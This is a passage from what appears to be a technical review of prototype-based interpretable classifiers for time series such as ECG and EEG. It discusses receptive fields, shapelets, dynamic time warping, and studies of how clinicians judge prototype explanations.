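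Results on individual datasets vary much more than the ranks suggest. On one handwriting dataset, ProtoTSNet scored 20.2% and LITEMVTime scored 64.1%. ProtoTSNet's largest lead was on DuckDuckGeese, where it scored 68.8% and the next best method, ROCKET, scored 52.0%.

The most accurate prototypes are not always the easiest to display. Małkus and colleagues chose the prototype length for each dataset by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out parts of the training data. On ten of the 30 datasets, the best length was the whole series, so the explanation doesn't single out any part of the curve. On DuckDuckGeese, the best length was 1% of the series, so a prototype covers about three time steps in 1,345 channels and can't be read as a curve.

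## Does seeing the trajectory make the comparison readable?

Explaining an image prototype involves three substitutions: a training example stands in for a vector, a region of the input for a latent patch, and visual likeness for a small distance. Plotting a time series greatly improves the first substitution. A viewer can say, for example, that one heartbeat's peak is 0.3 millivolts lower than another's and comes 40 milliseconds later, which is more precise than anyone can be about the difference between two crops of a sparrow's head.

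But the network still compares latent vectors. The plot doesn't show whether the height, the delay or something else produced the similarity score, or how much of the signal around the plotted segment affected it.

### How much of the signal does a segment depend on?

For a convolutional backbone, one can calculate the receptive field of a plotted segment. Each layer with filters $k$ time steps wide adds $k-1$ steps to what the output depends on. If there are $n$ such layers and the filters move one step at a time, a prototype of $L$ latent steps depends on

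$$L + n(k-1)$$

time steps of the input. A 20-step prototype after three layers of width seven depends on $20 + 18 = 38$ steps, so an explanation that highlights 20 steps shows little more than half of the signal that could have mattered.

Małkus and colleagues write that mapping ProtoTSNet's prototypes back to the recording involves the receptive field, but their paper does not give the number of layers or the filter widths. The table assumes three layers with filters of width seven and uses the prototype lengths that worked best on four of their datasets.

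| Dataset | Series length | Prototype length | Steps it could depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RacketSports | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| Libras | 45 | 22 | 40 |
| Cricket | 1,197 | 120 | 138 |
| EigenWorms | 17,984 | 180 | 198 |

The surrounding time steps matter most when the prototype is short. Under this assumption, three highlighted steps in RacketSports could depend on 70% of the series, and a segment covering half of a Libras hand movement could depend on nearly the whole movement. For the two long series, the highlighted segment would be close to the true receptive field.

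The receptive field grows much faster in networks that shrink the time axis. ProtoECGNet, by Sethi and colleagues, reads ten-second ECGs with 12 leads (different electrical views of the heart) at 100 samples per second. One of its three branches, which handles diagnoses that depend on the shape of a wave, reduces the 1,000 samples to 32 latent steps. A prototype covers three of these steps, which the explanation shows as 3/32 of the recording, or 0.94 seconds.

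The shape branch uses a modified ResNet-18 as its backbone. If it keeps that network's usual step sizes, one latent step depends on 435 samples and three neighbouring steps on 499, or about five seconds. At 70 beats a minute, the highlighted stretch contains about one heartbeat and the receptive field about six. Sethi and colleagues handled rhythm in a separate branch, but a prototype in the shape branch could still respond to the spacing between beats. Samples near the edge of a receptive field usually have less influence than those in the middle, so five seconds is an upper limit.

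The similarity score also covers more than the highlighted stretch. ProtoECGNet slides each prototype along the recording and averages the five highest similarities. In one example, the network detects a heart attack affecting the front of the heart. The explanation gives a similarity of 9.09, averaged over five positions, but highlights only one of them, matching 5.0 to 5.9 seconds of the new recording with 8.9 to 9.8 seconds of a training recording.

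For rhythm diagnoses, ProtoECGNet takes all 12 leads as input and compares whole recordings. In the published example, the researchers highlighted one lead in blue to guide the reader. The same colour marks the matched region in the heart attack example, so a reader could easily mistake the highlighting for a result of the network's calculation.

In PDFTime, the network presented in *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*, each latent step can depend on the whole series, so none belongs to a limited stretch of the signal. The network first breaks the series into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiplies each frequency by a learned weight, and transforms the result back. Each frequency value depends on all the time steps, so every value after this operation can too. Convolutional layers and a transformer follow before the network compares anything with a prototype.

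PDFTime's last step is easier to read. It measures the cosine similarity between the latent vector $z$ and each prototype $p_k^c$ of class $c$, and combines them into a class score:

$$s_c = \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{sim}(z, p_k^c)}{T}\right)$$

The constant $T$ controls how strongly the closest prototypes dominate. A softmax over these scores cancels the logarithm, so the probability of a class is the sum of one term per prototype, divided by the same sum over all classes, and each prototype supplies a definite share of the probability. PDFTime was the most accurate method on 80 of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. Its prototypes are running averages of latent vectors, so a plot of any one recording would only approximate them.

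### Which kind of likeness counts?

Two curves can be alike in several ways, and Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl built three of them into their artificial data. In the first channel, a class pattern could occur anywhere in the series. In the second, its position mattered, and in the third, the pattern was in the frequency. They show each single-channel prototype as the training series closest to it in latent space, which in all three cases is just a curve over time. Someone who didn't know how the data were made would have to guess whether a bump at step 30 matters because of its shape or its position. The crop of the white pelican was ambiguous in the same way.

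The network ProtoPMed-EEG classifies seizures and similar patterns in electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a clinician using their network still has to infer how much the distance between peaks, their amplitude and other qualities count towards the similarity. When this is unclear, the clinician can look at other recordings nearby in latent space.

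A recording's ten nearest neighbours in latent space had the same label more often in ProtoPMed-EEG than in a comparable network without prototypes. This is useful evidence that neighbours tend to share a diagnosis, but recordings can share a diagnosis without looking alike, and the measure doesn't show which feature made them neighbours.

The question is at least easier to investigate with curves than with photographs. A user could raise one peak by 10%, delay it by 50 milliseconds or lengthen a pause, then recalculate the similarity score. Height and timing are separate numbers, whereas Nauta and colleagues' changes to texture and shape in photographs overlapped. The altered signal might still be unlike anything in the training data, so a lower score would not be conclusive.

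### Comparing the curves themselves

A classifier can avoid the gap between visual likeness and latent distance by comparing the raw signals. The simplest way is to use shapelets, the short, distinctive pieces of signal mentioned in the previous section. In its basic form, the distance between a series $x$ and a shapelet $q$ of length $L$ is

$$d^2(x,q) = \min_s \sum_{t=1}^{L} (x_{s+t-1} - q_t)^2$$

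This is ProtoTSNet's calculation, done on measured values instead of latent ones. Suppose the shapelet is (0, 2, 0) and the signal is (0, 0, 1.5, 0, 1), both in millivolts. The best match starts at the signal's second value, where the squared distance is 0.25. A viewer who lays one curve over the other can see that this distance comes entirely from the signal's peak being half a millivolt lower than the shapelet's.

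Faint noise can't change a raw distance much either. If no measurement changes by more than $\eta$, the triangle inequality limits the change in $d$ to $\eta\sqrt{L}$. For a 20-step shapelet and noise of at most 0.01 millivolts, the limit is about 0.045 millivolts. A backbone generally has no limit this small, because its layers can amplify a small change. Such amplification let Hoffmann and colleagues move a match from a bird's head to its stomach. Małkus and colleagues did not run this kind of test on ProtoTSNet, so their results don't show whether faint noise could move its matches along the curve.

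Comparing raw signals doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. On the 25 datasets where both methods finished, the shapelet-based method in the ProtoTSNet study was 1.7 percentage points more accurate on average. That lead comes from one dataset, EthanolConcentration, where the shapelet-based method scored 75.7% and ProtoTSNet scored 29.4%. Without it, ProtoTSNet leads by 0.2 points. The two methods can still differ widely on individual datasets, in either direction. Shapelets scored 40.6% on a handwriting dataset where ProtoTSNet scored 20.2%, but 67.0% on spoken digits, where ProtoTSNet scored 94.0%.

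However, that shapelet-based method passes the distances to a rotation forest, a large collection of decision trees that work with recombined versions of their inputs. Małkus and colleagues note that this may make the explanation harder to understand. Users can check each distance but not how the forest combines them, whereas ProtoTSNet uses a simple final sum over distances that users can't check. The comparison doesn't show how accurate the shapelets would be with a simple sum.

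Shapelets compare signals step by step, which works badly when one person makes the same gesture faster than another. Dynamic time warping solves this by letting either series stretch. It calculates $h[i,j]$, the lowest total cost of aligning the first $i$ steps of a series $x$ with the first $j$ steps of a prototype $y$:

$$h[i,j] = (x_i - y_j)^2 + \min\big(h[i-1,j],\ h[i,j-1],\ h[i-1,j-1]\big)$$

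For example, the series (0, 1, 1, 3) is at distance zero from the prototype (0, 1, 3), because both of its 1s can align with the prototype's single 1. A viewer can check this by drawing lines between the aligned points.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Neural Networks and Dynamic Time Warping for Adaptive Time Series Classification*, turn this method into a trainable network. They start with real series as prototypes and shorten them by repeatedly merging the most similar neighbouring points. They also stop one input step from aligning with several prototype points, which simplifies the rule to

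$$h_t[j] = (x_t - y_j)^2 + \min\big(h_{t-1}[j],\ h_{t-1}[j-1]\big)$$

Each value now depends only on the current input and the values from the previous time step, so the calculation has the form of a recurrent network. Training can then adjust the points of each prototype directly. Qu and colleagues report that the network significantly outperforms earlier methods when labelled examples are scarce and is competitive when they are plentiful.

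These prototypes are already curves, so they need no decoder. But the network applies a learned linear map to the input before comparing it with them. With a single channel, the map only rescales and shifts the curve, which could be reversed in the explanation. With several channels, the map can mix them, so a plot of the original measurements would no longer show exactly what the network compared.

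Time warping also largely ignores duration. A flat pause in a heartbeat that exactly matches the prototype's level adds nothing to the distance, whether it lasts half a second or two seconds. Shortening may already have reduced the pause in the prototype to a single point. The length of a pause can be the most important part of the curve to a cardiologist, so a viewer has to know that the prototype's horizontal axis no longer shows real time.

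### Too many curves, and too few people who can read them

Hand movements are unusually easy to display. Of the 30 datasets that Małkus and colleagues used, only eight have two or three channels, and some of those channels don't represent positions. Eleven have more than ten channels. For one of these, PEMS-SF, the best prototype length was the whole series of 144 steps in 963 channels, or 138,672 measurements.

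Separate prototypes for each channel, as in the network by Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl, keep the individual plots simple, but the viewer has to read the relationship between channels from a list of similarity scores. Some prototypes, such as MMPNet's, can't be plotted. Elhadri and colleagues list how to define and interpret prototypes for sensor data as an unsolved problem. Only four of the 53 papers in their survey deal with sequences.

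Even a complete plot helps only people who can read it. The network in *ProtoEEGNet* looks for brief EEG spikes that can be a sign of epilepsy. Each input lasts one second and has 37 channels of 128 samples. The backbone compresses these 4,736 measurements into 128 numbers, and each prototype represents the entire second because the channels have to be read together. The explanation therefore shows two sets of 37 curves side by side.

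Specialists can read such plots but often disagree about them. Eight physicians labelled each of the 16,646 recordings, and the network predicts how many of the eight saw a spike. It has nine classes, from zero votes to eight, with 12 prototypes each. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, because the explanation can show that a new recording resembles one that divided the experts. But disagreement also limits how well latent distance can match human judgement, since no measure of similarity can agree with all the experts when they split four to four on what a curve shows.

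Using prototypes did not make the network less accurate. Its AUROC was 0.861, compared with 0.855 for SpikeNet, which supplied its backbone and has no prototypes. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

### What medical readers make of the prototypes

Two physicians rated every prototype in ProtoECGNet from 1 to 5. The cardiologist gave average scores of 4.29 for how well a prototype represented its diagnosis and 4.48 for the clarity of the signal. The internist gave 3.59 and 4.73, so a physician can find a curve easy to read without finding it a good example of the diagnosis. Sethi and colleagues excluded recordings that the physicians thought were mislabeled, which may have raised the scores. ProtoECGNet's average AUROC over 71 diagnoses was 0.913, compared with 0.925 for the best network without prototypes.

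Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, tested matches as well as prototypes. Their network learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled ECGs. During this stage, training rewards it for giving two recordings of the same patient similar sets of prototype scores. To assign the prototypes to diagnoses, the method calculates how well each prototype $k$ separates recordings with diagnosis $l$ from the rest:

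$$q_{k,l} = \frac{\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(v^{+} + v^{-})}}$$

Here $\bar a^{+}$ and $v^{+}$ are the mean and variance of the prototype's similarity scores for recordings with the diagnosis, and $\bar a^{-}$ and $v^{-}$ are the mean and variance for recordings without it. The method chooses the assignment with the highest total, then projects each prototype onto a real recording that has the prototype's diagnosis.

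Seven final-year medical students judged explanations for 20 recordings covering four diagnoses. They compared ProtoSSL with a network that used ProtoECGNet's approach of learning prototypes from labelled recordings.

| Measure | ProtoSSL | Prototypes learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Prototype and new recording are a convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% |
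| AUROC on the full test set | 0.881 | 0.900 |

The study was small, but all seven students rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions. This follows from the p-value for each question, 0.0156, which is the lowest this statistical test can give with seven participants.

The network whose prototypes the students preferred was less accurate. Song and colleagues suggest that training with labels can select patterns that are useful for classification but that people don't consider clear examples. They conclude that researchers need to measure the agreement between human and model similarity separately for each model. ProtoSSL reached an AUROC of 0.911 after further training, but the students judged only the version without it. The prototypes may have become less typical as accuracy improved during that training.

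Song and colleagues adapted their design from a study by Davoodi and colleagues, in which participants accepted only 32% to 43% of the matches from image networks. Curves may partly explain the higher acceptance here, but the studies also differ in other ways. The students had learned to read ECGs, while the image study used online workers. Song and colleagues also included only recordings that both networks had classified correctly, so the students never saw a plausible match for a wrong diagnosis.

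Barnett and colleagues tested whether ProtoPMed-EEG helped people reach the right answer. Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, sorted 100 recordings into six categories twice, two weeks apart. They had the network's help only one of those times, and half of the original group got it first. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and every participant improved. They took about 32 seconds per recording with help and 25 seconds without.

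This is a large improvement, but the prototypes may not have caused it. The screen showed a similar prototype next to each recording, along with a bar chart of the network's predictions, so participants could have chosen the category with the tallest bar. Separating the two effects would require another group that saw the bar chart without the prototype. The researchers also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the study provides little evidence about disputed recordings, for which a clinician would have most reason to want an explanation. In the full dataset, two experts gave the same label only 52% of the time on average.
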